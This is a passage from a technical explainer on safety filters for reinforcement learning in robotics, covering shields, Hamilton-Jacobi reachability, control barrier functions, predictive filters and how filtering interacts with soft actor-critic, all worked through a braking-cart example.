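Condition 2 applies again in every later state, so the machine can avoid failure forever. If the next state is partly random, Oh and colleagues require every possible next state, however unlikely, to lie in $\Omega$. Their guarantee therefore rules out failure rather than just making it improbable.

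One safe set for the cart consists of all states in which it stands still or reverses and $d$ is at least 0. The cart can stay in this set by coasting, but it can't drive up to the loading mark without leaving the set. Larger safe sets exist. Any union of safe sets is also safe, because each state still has the action that kept it in its original set. The union of all safe sets is therefore the *largest safe set*, $\Omega^*$. No controller can avoid failure forever from a state outside $\Omega^*$. If one could, the states along its path would form a safe set, so $\Omega^*$ would already include them.

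The cart's largest safe set follows from its brakes. From speed $v$, full braking takes $v/2$ seconds and $v^2/4$ metres. If the cart is moving towards the wall, it is therefore safe when

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{4},$$

and if it is standing still or reversing, $d \ge 0$ is enough. The required distance is 0.25 m at 1 m/s, 1 m at 2 m/s and 2.25 m at 3 m/s.

The *safe actions* in state $s$ are those that keep the machine in the safe set:

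$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : f(s,a) \in \Omega\}.$$

A *fallback policy* is a controller that picks a safe action in every state of $\Omega$. The cart's fallback policy can be to brake fully while it moves towards the wall and coast otherwise.

A filter is a function $\phi(s,a)$. A *perfect filter* uses $\Omega^*$, always returns a safe action, and returns $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already safe. This definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. If the policy proposes an unsafe acceleration of +2 m/s², a perfect filter may substitute full braking or the strongest acceleration that is still safe.

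### Why the learner's proposals cannot cause failure

The system starts in state $s_0$. At step $t$ the learner proposes action $a_t$, the filter returns $\phi(s_t,a_t)$, and the system moves to $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \phi(s_t,a_t))$. If $s_0$ is in a safe set $\Omega$ and the filter always returns an action from $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$, the system never enters the failure set.

The claim that a filter makes training safe follows from these definitions by induction. Suppose $s_t$ is in $\Omega$. By condition 2, $A_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ is not empty, so the filter has at least one action to return. By the definition of a safe action, any action it returns leads to a state $s_{t+1}$ in $\Omega$. Since $s_0$ is in $\Omega$, so is every later state, and by condition 1 none of them is a failure state.

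This argument uses the proposals only as an input to $\phi$, so it holds even if they come from someone trying to crash the cart. The proof also works for any safe set, not only the largest. With a smaller set, the filter intervenes more often, which may reduce performance but does not reduce safety.

### The cart's limit at 1.3 metres

Let $h = d - v^2/4$, the distance that would be left if the cart braked fully from now on. Putting the cart's equations of motion into this formula gives the value after one step:

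$$h' = h - (a+2)(0.05v + 0.0025a).$$

With $a = -2$ the second term vanishes, so full braking leaves the margin unchanged. At ordinary driving speeds, any other action reduces it.

At 1.3 m and 2 m/s, $h$ is 0.3 m. An action is safe if $h'$ is at least 0, which means $(a+2)(0.1 + 0.0025a) \le 0.3$. Multiplying by 400 and collecting terms gives

$$a^2 + 42a - 40 \le 0, \qquad a \le -21 + \sqrt{481} \approx 0.93.$$

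The safe actions therefore range from −2 to about 0.93 m/s². The cart may still accelerate at almost half strength, but if it accelerates at the upper limit, it must brake fully at every later step.

### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Few machines have a safe set that fits into one formula, and many filters never write the set down. Hsu and colleagues showed that such filters still share three parts: a *monitor* that checks the proposed action, an *intervention scheme* that changes the action if necessary, and a fallback policy that both rely on. The monitor may approve an action only if the fallback could keep the machine safe forever from the next state. It may also reject safe actions, which makes the filter stricter than necessary.

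The same induction applies, because at each step the machine executes either an approved action or the fallback's action, and the previous check established that the fallback works from the current state. The filter only has to keep the fallback available, even if the machine never uses it.

### Shields on finite models

The safe set is easiest to compute when there are finitely many states. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shields from a finite model of the surroundings and a rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must always hold and in what order events may happen. A program first translates the rule into a small automaton that tracks the relevant history, such as how long a valve has been open. It then combines the automaton with the model, marks every state that breaks the rule as a failure, and works backwards from those states to find the safe set.

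A coarse version of the cart is small enough to solve by hand. Its distance to the wall is a whole number of cells, and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. Each action lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, up to 3, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed. The program starts with all states in which the cart has not passed the wall and removes any state from which every action leads to a crash or to an already removed state.

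In the first round, the program removes distance 0 at speeds 2 and 3, and distance 1 at speed 3, because the cart crashes from these states even if it brakes. In the second round, it removes distance 2 at speed 3, because braking leads to distance 0 at speed 2, which was already removed, and keeping the speed crashes the cart at once. The third round removes nothing, so the computation is finished. The cart needs a distance of at least 0, 0, 1 and 3 cells at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3. These distances are the coarse counterpart of $v^2/4$, and the program found them without a formula for braking distance.

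If the environment can react in several ways, the program treats it as an opponent. A state then stays in the safe set only if some action keeps the system in that set however the environment reacts. While the machine runs, the shield looks up the safe actions for the current state.

The result is exact for the finite model, and it covers rules about timing as easily as rules about position. The drawback is the number of states. At ten steps a second, a timer that counts to three seconds multiplies that number by about 30, and a second such timer multiplies it by about 30 again.

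When a machine has continuous states, rounding them also rules out some safe actions. Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which work on a finite abstraction of the machine, from other safety filters, which use the continuous states directly. Suppose an abstraction of the real cart has cells that each span 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s. The cell that contains 1.3 m and 2 m/s also contains 1.3 m and almost 2.1 m/s, and an action counts as safe only if it is safe throughout the cell. The strongest acceleration allowed therefore drops from 0.93 to −0.11 m/s², and somewhat further once the program also rounds the next state. Smaller cells rule out fewer safe actions but increase the number of states.

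### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* applies the same backward computation to continuous states, but uses numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. The idea comes from Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. In such a game, the yes-or-no question is whether the pursuer catches the evader, and the numerical question is how close the pursuer gets. As Hsu and colleagues recount, Isaacs showed that the best strategies for the numerical question also answer the yes-or-no question.

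For the cart, the question changes from whether it will hit the wall to how close it will come if it drives as safely as possible. The designer supplies a model and a function $g(s)$ that is negative exactly in the failure set, such as the cart's distance to the wall. The computer then looks for a *safety value function* $V$ that satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

It starts with $V = g$, substitutes this into the right-hand side, and repeats with each result until the values stop changing. The minimum makes $V(s)$ the lowest value of $g$ over the whole future, and the maximum means that the best action is taken at every step. The largest safe set consists of all states with $V(s) \ge 0$. If the cart is moving towards the wall, $V$ is $d - v^2/4$, the quantity $h$ from above, apart from small effects within a single step.

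To allow for disturbances, the designer bounds them, and the equation assumes the worst one at each step. With brakes that might deliver as little as 1.5 m/s², the cart would need $v^2/3$ metres to stop instead of $v^2/4$.

At run time, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and looks up its value. If the value is at least 0, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest value, which is full braking for the cart. Apart from numerical error, this is a perfect filter.

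The method needs a lot of memory because the computer stores $V$ on a grid. With 30 grid points per variable, the cart's two variables need 900 numbers. A machine with six state variables needs 729 million, or about 3 gigabytes at four bytes each, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six. Each further variable multiplies the size by 30. The Minitaur, the small robot that learned to walk in 2018, has eight motors, each with a position and a speed. Those 16 variables would need about $4 \times 10^{23}$ numbers, before counting the motion of the body.

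More powerful hardware barely raises this limit, because each additional variable requires 30 times the memory. It can solve small problems much faster, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor on the robot. Splitting the problem into smaller ones helps more, for machines that allow it, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, cites a method for doing this. For example, a cart that moves in two directions between straight walls, with a separate motor for each direction, can be treated as two independent carts, which together need 1,800 numbers instead of 810,000.

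### Control barrier functions

With too many variables for a grid, a designer who understands the machine may still be able to write down a suitable function by hand. A *control barrier function* is a function $h(s)$ that is at least 0 on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. It must also be possible, in every state of that set, to find an available action with

$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and the *gain* $\kappa$ is a positive number that the designer picks. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of $h$ on the right.) The condition limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of the safe set. Far from the edge, $h$ can fall quickly, and at the edge it can't fall at all. If the condition holds at every instant, $h$ stays above $h(0)e^{-\kappa t}$ and never becomes negative.

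The filter looks for the action closest to the proposal that satisfies the condition:

$$\min_a\ \|a - a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,a) \ge -\kappa h(s).$$

If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do, this is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Hsu and colleagues trace the idea to Wieland and its present form to Ames. In 2014, Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada applied it to adaptive cruise control, a problem much like the cart's. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) cites later uses in collision avoidance for aircraft and in teams of robots. Oh and colleagues write that reinforcement learning researchers have used barrier functions both to guarantee safety and to guide learning by narrowing the policies the learner can explore.

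Not every function that describes the danger will do. The obvious candidate for the cart is the distance itself, $h = d$. Its rate of change is $-v$, which no acceleration can alter at that instant. At 1.3 m and 2 m/s with a gain of 1, the condition would demand a speed of at most 1.3 m/s, and the cart could not comply. The function has to include the speed, as $h = d - v^2/4$ does. Its rate of change is

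$$\dot h = -v - \frac{v}{2}\,a,$$

and the barrier condition becomes

$$a \le \frac{2\kappa h}{v} - 2.$$

Full braking gives $\dot h = 0$, so the condition has a solution in every safe state. At 1.3 m and 2 m/s, $h$ is 0.3 and the filter limits acceleration to at most $0.3\kappa - 2$ m/s², where $\kappa$ is the gain. With a gain of 1, the limit is −1.7 m/s², which is nearly full braking. A gain of 5 raises it to −0.5 m/s², and a gain of 10 raises it to 1.0 m/s². At 2 m/s, an exact filter lets the cart coast until it is 1.2 m from the wall. A gain of 5 requires some braking from 1.4 m, and a gain of 1 requires it from 3 m.

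Driving is smoother when the filter starts intervening early. Suppose the policy keeps proposing an acceleration of 1.0 m/s² from the same state. The table shows the acceleration, in m/s², that each of three filters executes in the first four steps.

| Filter | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking if the proposal is unsafe | −2.0 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Nearest safe action | +0.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
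| Barrier condition, gain 5 | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.8 |

All three filters prevent the crash, and those in the top two rows are perfect. Switching to full braking makes the cart jerk back and forth, which is the chatter Hsu and colleagues describe for filters that switch to a fallback. Choosing the nearest safe action stops the oscillation, but it uses up the whole margin at once and then brakes as hard as possible. The barrier filter increases braking gradually, but it interferes with actions that were still safe.

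A barrier function takes about as little computation at run time as a value function, but finding one is difficult. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe the construction as difficult in general for nonlinear machines, and note that the resulting safe set is usually smaller than the largest one. Hsu and colleagues add that existing methods work only for restricted classes of machines. When a value function $V$ is available and smooth, it is itself a valid barrier function for the largest safe set. The cart's $h$ is an example.

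### What a step of finite length does to the guarantee

With a gain of 10, the barrier filter allows an acceleration of 1.0 m/s², which is more than the true limit of 0.93 m/s². One step later, the cart is 1.095 m from the wall and moving at 2.1 m/s, but it needs 1.1025 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at 0.17 m/s.

The function $h$ is correct, and so is the calculation of the limit. The trouble is that the barrier condition concerns a single instant and assumes that the controller can correct the action continuously. The real cart keeps the same acceleration for 0.1 s. It gets faster during that time, so the margin shrinks faster than it did at the start. The exact change over one step is

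$$h' = h + 0.1\,\dot h - 0.0025\,a(a+2).$$

The continuous condition leaves out the last term. This term helps the cart while it brakes and works against it while it accelerates, by up to 0.02 m at full acceleration.

Hsu and colleagues prove the safety of barrier filters for gains below 1 divided by the length of the step, a limit of 10 for the cart. They neglect the extra term in their proof, as they acknowledge in a footnote. As a result, a gain of 9.9 satisfies their condition but still allows 0.97 m/s² in this state, which is too much. The gain here must not exceed 9.77.

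However low the gain, the condition does not restrict a cart at rest, because $\dot h$ is zero when $v = 0$, whatever the acceleration. If the cart starts at rest 1 cm from the wall, one step at +2 m/s² brings it to the wall at 0.2 m/s.

Shorter steps reduce the error quickly because it grows with the square of the step length. At 0.01 s it is at most 0.2 mm instead of 2 cm. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, proved a related bound for a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly. With a step length $\Delta t$ and a largest one-step error $\mu$,

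$$h_k \ge (1 - \kappa\,\Delta t)^k h_0 - \frac{\mu}{\kappa\,\Delta t},$$

provided that $\kappa\,\Delta t$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The last term bounds how far below zero $h$ can fall, and it vanishes as the steps get shorter. They consider the continuous condition good enough for simulations with steps of up to about 0.01 s. A real robot may not be able to run its whole control loop that fast.

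An engineer can also keep a reserve. If the cart's filter brakes fully whenever the margin is below 2 cm, the error can never use up that reserve.

The cleanest solution is to predict the next state and put the condition on that. The discrete-time version, which Schoellig and colleagues use throughout, requires

$$h(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(s), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

where $\lambda$ is the fraction of the margin that one step may use up. It corresponds to the gain times the step length. The table compares the strongest acceleration that each version allows at 1.3 m and 2 m/s.

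| Gain | $\lambda$ | Continuous condition | Discrete condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1.70 | −1.69 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the discrete condition only requires the next state to be safe, so it gives the exact limit. However, the optimisation problem is harder because the next value of $h$ is generally not linear in the action. For the cart, the filter only has to solve a quadratic equation, but for other machines it may have to solve a small nonconvex program, where a solver can stop at a poor solution.

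Even the discrete condition checks only the ends of a step. Suppose the cart is 1 mm from the wall, moving towards it at 5 cm/s, and the policy proposes −1 m/s². At the end of the step the cart is again 1 mm from the wall and moving away, so both states are safe. But the cart needs 1.25 mm to stop at that deceleration, so it touches the wall during the step. Full braking would have stopped it in 0.6 mm. This contact is harmless, but with long steps and fast machines, checking only the ends can miss a harmful collision. The filter should therefore also check the closest point of the predicted path.

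### Predictive filters

A *predictive safety filter* searches at every step for a plan that starts with the proposed action and ends somewhere safe. It needs neither a grid nor a barrier function that covers the whole working area. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed such a filter so that any reinforcement learning algorithm could run on a machine with limits without having to account for them.

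The designer supplies a model, the failure set and a small *terminal set*, a safe set with a known controller, such as all positions in which the machine stands still. The filter then chooses $N$ actions that solve

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \|a_0 - a_{\text{proposed}}\|^2$$

subject to $s_{i+1} = f(s_i,a_i)$, with no $s_i$ in the failure set and $s_N$ in the terminal set. The machine executes only $a_0$, and the filter solves a new problem at the next step. If a plan that starts with the proposed action exists, the proposal goes through unchanged.

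Once the filter has found a plan, it can always find another. After the machine executes $a_0$, the remaining actions $a_1,\dots,a_{N-1}$ still lead into the terminal set, where the known controller can supply one more action to complete a valid plan of length $N$. The set of states from which a plan exists is therefore a safe set in the sense defined above, and the filter does not need to compute it.

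This set depends on the horizon $N$. At 2 m/s the cart needs ten steps of full braking to stop. With a ten-step horizon and standing still as the terminal set, the only feasible plan is to brake fully from the first step, however far away the wall is. With eleven steps the filter allows coasting. With twelve or more, the distance to the wall limits the acceleration, and the strongest acceleration allowed is about 0.93 again. A filter with a ten-step horizon would therefore limit the cart to 1.8 m/s even on an empty track.

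Limited computing time favours the opposite choice. When the dynamics are linear and the limits have straight edges, as with the cart, the search is a quadratic program. For a nonlinear machine, as Schoellig and colleagues note, it is a nonconvex program over the whole horizon, which the filter has to solve within one control step. If the solver fails or takes too long, the filter can execute the next action of the previous plan. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists such a fallback, recent state estimates and justified bounds on their error among the things a filter needs besides a correct optimisation.

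A variant that needs less computation, *model predictive shielding*, replaces the search with a simulation of the proposed action followed by a fixed fallback policy. If the simulated machine reaches the terminal set without failing, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Oh and colleagues used this kind of check in the filter that kept their simulated car free of violations. The policy's freedom depends on the fallback. If the cart's fallback braked at only 1 m/s², the filter would require 2 m of stopping distance at 2 m/s instead of 1 m.

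Predictive filters can also work without a map. Hsu and colleagues prove this for a static building, assuming the robot knows its own position and motion exactly and its sensors never register an obstacle as free space. The filter counts everything the robot has not yet seen as part of the failure set and rejects any action after which the robot could not brake to a stop within the space it has seen. If the cart could see only 1.3 m ahead, it would have to treat the edge of its view as the wall. At 2 m/s, it could accelerate at no more than 0.93 m/s² until it saw farther.

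The argument that a new plan always exists fails if the machine doesn't follow the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can leave the filter without a valid plan. They add a second optimisation problem, which always has a solution because it penalises violations of slightly tightened limits instead of forbidding them. Its solution steers the machine back to states from which the original filter works. On the cart, the tightened limit would be an imaginary wall a few centimetres in front of the real one, so a small error could push the cart past the imaginary wall and still leave it room to recover.

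The action nearest to the proposal can also be a poor choice for the task. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) tests predictive filters with horizons of 10 and 20 steps (1 and 2 s) around a soft actor-critic policy in simulation. The policy outputs a mixture of several Gaussians, which can represent several alternatives at once. A standard filter that followed only the most heavily weighted alternative stopped the robot near a wall, and it never reached its goal. The same happened with a filter that solved a separate optimisation problem for each alternative at each step and executed the feasible plan with the highest estimated return. A third filter, which used the whole mixture as its objective, was equally safe but redirected the robot to the left and on to its goal.

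### Computing the safe actions in advance

Predictive filters do most of their computation while the machine is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (2026) moves this computation offline, using a predictive control model to find the feasible combinations of state and action. At run time, the filter projects each proposed action onto this set. For the cart, the set contains every combination of distance, speed and acceleration for which the cart can still stop in time. At 1.3 m and 2 m/s, the filter would look up the allowed range of accelerations, −2 to 0.93, and reduce any higher proposal to 0.93.

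This makes the run-time step short and predictable, and the learner can use the same filter during training and afterwards. Storing the set as a grid, however, requires a dimension for every action variable as well as every state variable, so the cart's table would have three dimensions instead of two. The paper reports safe exploration and stable learning on real hardware, a nonlinear test rig with one degree of freedom. Such a rig typically has two state variables, a position and a speed, as the cart does, so the experiment provides little evidence about machines with many joints.

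## What a filter does to the learner's updates

When a filter changes an action, the learner observes the result of an action it did not propose. Suppose the cart is 1.3 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 2.0 m/s². The filter changes this to 0.93 m/s², and the reward and next state result from the changed action. A filter that works perfectly keeps the cart safe however the learner handles this mismatch, but premise 4, that the learner still improves on filtered experience, could fail.

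### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they change an action. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it, either the fallback policy's action or a random safe action. *Projection* picks the safe action nearest to the unsafe one. *Masking* stops the learner from choosing an unsafe action. If the list of actions is finite, masking sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest. For continuous actions, they found no existing masking method, so they proposed mapping the full range linearly onto the safe range.

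When the cart is at 1.3 m and moving at 2 m/s, the safe accelerations range from −2 to 0.93 m/s². The table shows what the motors would carry out.

| Proposal | Replacement (full braking) | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | −2.0 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Masking changes proposals that were already safe, but different proposals still produce different actions. The published version requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, which on the cart would leave only −0.93 to 0.93 and rule out hard braking. At 1.1 m and the same speed, no range centred on zero is safe. The table uses an off-centre range, which works for a single motor, but with several motors the safe actions may not form a box.

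The methods also change what the learner explores. If the policy proposes accelerations uniformly, 27% of its proposals are above 0.93. Projection changes all of these to 0.93, whereas random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range. On the cart, one step at 0.93 also uses up the whole margin, and the policy's proposals have no effect during the ten or so steps of full braking that follow. Krasowski and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left very few safe actions. They suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the limit instead.

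The experiments compared the methods on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The learners were soft actor-critic, TD3, DQN (an older algorithm for discrete actions) and two versions of PPO, one for continuous and one for discrete actions. Each learner was trained ten times per configuration. No filtered learner committed a violation, while the unfiltered ones still committed some after their rewards had levelled off. Filtered learners also earned more reward at the start and converged about as fast as the unfiltered ones, or faster.

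On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened much less often than projection. Masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the program needed a backup.

This is good evidence for premise 4 on these two tasks, but weaker evidence about soft actor-critic, which was one of five learners in the averages. Balancing also suits a filter, because the learner's target state lies well inside the safe set. The cart's loading mark, however, is just short of the wall, so a good policy has to work close to the limit, where a random safe action is often a poor one.

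### Action aliasing

Projection turns proposals of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 into the same acceleration, so all three lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). With several motors, all the unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to a flat limit project to the same point. Where two limits meet at a corner, a whole wedge of proposals projects to that corner.

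If the critic learns the value of proposed actions, then a critic without errors must satisfy

$$Q(s,1.0) = Q(s,1.5) = Q(s,2.0) = Q(s,0.93).$$

The critic's value estimate is flat for proposals above the filter's limit, so soft actor-critic has no slope to follow there. Suppose the limit is 0.93 and the best acceleration is 0.5, but the policy's mean is 1.5, with the usual standard deviation of 0.18. Fewer than one proposal in a thousand falls below the limit, so the critic almost never pulls the mean down. With a mean of 1.0, about 35% of proposals fall below the limit, and learning can proceed. A deterministic policy such as TD3's has no such spread when it computes its update.

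Under soft actor-critic's formula for the ideal policy, aliasing also increases the share of proposals that exceed the limit. In the earlier example, the limit is 1.0 and the critic's estimate is $-2(a-0.8)^2$. Without a filter, 19% of the ideal policy's proposals exceed the limit at a temperature of 0.2. With projection, the estimate stays at its boundary value of −0.08 from 1.0 to 2.0. Proposals in that range are rated only 0.08 below the best action and add entropy, so their share rises to 59%. At a temperature of 0.02, it rises from 0.2% to 9%. Automatic tuning would reduce the effect by lowering the temperature.

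Random replacement has the opposite effect in this example. An unsafe proposal leads to a random safe acceleration, whose average value is −4.88, so the ideal policy almost never proposes an acceleration above the limit. This may partly explain why replacement intervened less often than projection in the benchmark. A real policy network would have to approximate the sharp drop at the limit with a Gaussian, so it would have to keep the Gaussian's mean some distance below the limit.

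### A filter in the environment or in the policy

There are two ways to describe the same loop to a learning algorithm. In one, the filter is part of the environment. The learner proposes 2.0, and the world happens to respond as if it had proposed 0.93. The learning algorithm needs no changes. In the other, the filter is the last layer of the policy, so the policy's output is 0.93 and the critic only ever evaluates safe actions. The program then has to differentiate through the filter. With $\Phi$ for the projection and $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the chain rule gives

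$$\nabla_\theta \Phi(s,\pi_\theta(s)) = \nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s).$$

Markgraf and colleagues proved that the optimal value function is the same in both cases, so in principle neither approach lowers the achievable reward. The two approaches differ in how they lose information about unsafe proposals.

When the filter is in the environment, the critic becomes flat beyond the limit only insofar as it has learned the filter's effect accurately. A neural network tends to round off the corner at the limit, which leaves some slope beyond it, so an imperfect critic may help. When the filter is in the policy, the loss of slope is exact and permanent. For the cart, $\Phi(a) = \min(a, 0.93)$, whose derivative is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so an unsafe proposal contributes nothing to the update, however good the critic is. With several motors, the derivative is zero only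 in the direction perpendicular to the limit, so the policy can still learn to move along it.

The choice makes no difference for one group of algorithms. A2C, an on-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy, learns the value of each state rather than of each action, and Markgraf and colleagues proved that its updates are identical under both descriptions. They left soft actor-critic out of their theory because it would need extra derivations. Its policy update, like TD3's, differentiates through a critic that takes actions as input, so their results for TD3 are probably a better guide to it than their results for A2C.

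Both approaches have remedies. With the filter in the environment, the usual one is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

$$w\,\|a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}}\|^2.$$

At $w = 1$, the penalty is 1.14 for proposing 2.0, 0.32 for 1.5 and 0.005 for 1.0, so the critic's value again changes with the proposed action. In the example with the limit at 1.0 and a temperature of 0.2, a penalty of this kind reduces the share of unsafe proposals from 59% to 37% at $w = 1$ and to 16% at $w = 10$.

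When the filter is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward can't help, because the penalty's gradient is still multiplied by the filter's derivative, which is zero. Some programs therefore add the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls unsafe proposals back to the limit but never past it, and it doesn't account for their later effects. Markgraf and colleagues proposed training an additional critic to estimate all future corrections. Its gradient bypasses the filter and can move the policy inside the safe range, away from the limit.

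The experiments tested TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point past obstacles to a goal, and heating a building cheaply. Each configuration was trained seven times. Without remedies, TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With remedies, on every task at least one version with the filter in the policy did as well as or better than the penalised version with the filter in the environment. However, training with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

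Which remedy worked better depended on where the best actions lie. The additional critic did better when the goal was well inside the safe set, and the simple loss term did better on the obstacle course, where the shortest route runs along the limit. The cart resembles the obstacle course in this respect. The main comparison shows only the best of four penalty weights for each remedy, so it somewhat overstates how well the remedies work. On the pendulum, too large a weight made TD3 much worse when the filter was part of the environment. On the obstacle course, every remedy slightly reduced A2C's return.

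### Which action soft actor-critic should store

Soft actor-critic learns from records in its replay buffer, and designers fill these records in one of four ways. The program can store the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty in the reward, the executed action, or both actions as separate records. Apart from any penalty, the reward always comes from the action the motors executed.

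Storing the proposal is the simplest option. For the cart, the buffer records that a proposal of 2.0 led to 1.10 m and 2.09 m/s, which is true of a cart with this filter. The critic's target needs no change, because the next action $a'$ is drawn from the policy and evaluated as a proposal, like every other action in the buffer.

Storing the executed action gives the critic a true statement about the cart itself, and such a record remains correct if engineers later replace the filter. Soft actor-critic can use it because it is off-policy. But the critic then sees no unsafe actions during training, so its estimates for them are guesses. If rewards have grown as the cart got closer to the wall, the critic may guess that 2.0 is better than 0.93. The target has to avoid these guesses by filtering the next action as well:

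$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i\big(s',\Phi(s',a')\big) - \alpha\ln\pi(a'|s')\Big).$$

The policy update has the same problem. If the program maximises $Q$ at the unfiltered proposal, it moves the policy towards actions whose high value estimates aren't based on data.

In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) showed how much this can reduce returns. They trained TD3 and soft actor-critic on simulated robots with limits on their actions, such as a cap on the total power of the joints. Not all of these limits concern safety, but projection enforces them in the same way. The table gives mean returns over ten runs. The TD3 version that stored executed actions left its policy update unchanged, so the update didn't account for the projection. A "penalty" here is a term that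 grows with the size of the proposed action's violation.

| Task | TD3, executed | TD3, proposed | SAC, proposed | SAC, proposed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, torque limit | −4.7 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Cheetah, power limit | 6,062 | 8,255 | 9,448 | 9,973 |
| Hopper, power and torque limits | 987 | 3,179 | 3,257 | 2,992 |
| Walker, power and torque limits | 856 | 3,959 | 3,828 | 4,127 |

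Adding a penalty substantially improved the version that stores executed actions on some tasks. It raised the return from 987 to 2,245 on the hopper, but only from 856 to 931 on the walker. Kasaura and colleagues recommend soft actor-critic with stored proposals, with or without a penalty, as a first choice. This method was among the best under most of the limits, and it needs only one projection per robot step.

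In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, storing the executed action helped with projection filters but hurt with replacement filters, which usually change the action more. Averaged over all five learners, storing the learner's proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward for both types of filter, and that reward was higher than the average without a filter.

On-policy learners such as PPO have less choice about which action to store. PPO raises or lowers the probability of the actions it has recorded, and its formulas assume that its current policy chose them. Suppose a cart's policy proposes 2.0 and the filter brakes. If PPO records the braking, it treats that action as the policy's choice and adjusts its probability, even though the policy might rarely choose it. The damage from storing executed actions under action replacement was most visible with PPO. If PPO stores its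 proposals instead, its data match its policy, though aliasing remains.

### Differentiating through the filter

Soft actor-critic can store executed actions and still account for the filter by differentiating through it. Cinun and Hu (2026) did this in *SAFTER* with a four-legged robot that learned to walk past obstacles in simulation. The policy proposes a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate ten times a second, and an existing controller moves the legs. The filter checks whether the robot could stop without a collision if it began to slow down now.

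With 120 distance readings and 20 points along the predicted stopping path, this check involves 2,400 conditions. Cinun and Hu combined them into one by taking a smooth version of the minimum. If the combined value is at least 0, so is every separate value. The filter then has to satisfy only one linear condition, and an exact formula gives the nearest input that does so. Filtering 100 states at once took 2.5 ms, compared with 2.5 s for a filter that solved the full problem for each state. This speed matters during training because the target and the policy update each need a filtered action for every record in the batch.

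They trained each method five times and measured how many steps it took to reach a 90% success rate. Their method needed about 4.1 million steps, 30.6% fewer than ordinary soft actor-critic and 34% to 35% fewer than soft actor-critic with barrier filters that checked only the current state. Those barrier filters therefore slowed learning slightly compared with having no filter, so whether premise 4 holds depends on the kind of filter. A version of their method with the same prediction but a slower solver learned about as fast, so the gain came from looking ahead and not from the formula.

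Cinun and Hu also tested training with the wrong derivative. The filter stayed the same, but the program computed updates as if the executed action changed one for one with the proposal. On the cart, it would compute the update as if raising the proposal from 1.5 to 1.6 made the cart accelerate harder. They ran the finished policies, with the filter on, in three simulated environments increasingly different from the training maps. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

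| Derivative | Penalty for corrections | Slightly different | Moderately different | Very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | yes | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| One for one | yes | 89.8% | 41.6% | 6.2% |
| Exact | no | 95.6% | 94.4% | 76.2% |
| One for one | no | 76.8% | 9.0% | 2.0% |

The exact derivative did better in all six comparisons, mostly by a wide margin. The robot's command has three components and its filter has a single limit, so the projection removes information in only one direction out of three. This may explain why the result differs from the poor results that Markgraf and colleagues got with TD3 when the filter was in the policy. On the cart, which has one action, the exact derivative would be zero for every unsafe proposal. The ablation doesn't include a version that stores proposals, so it can't show whether differentiating through the filter is worth the trouble.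 The spread that Cinun and Hu report comes from different evaluation seeds, so it doesn't measure how much the success rates would vary between training runs.
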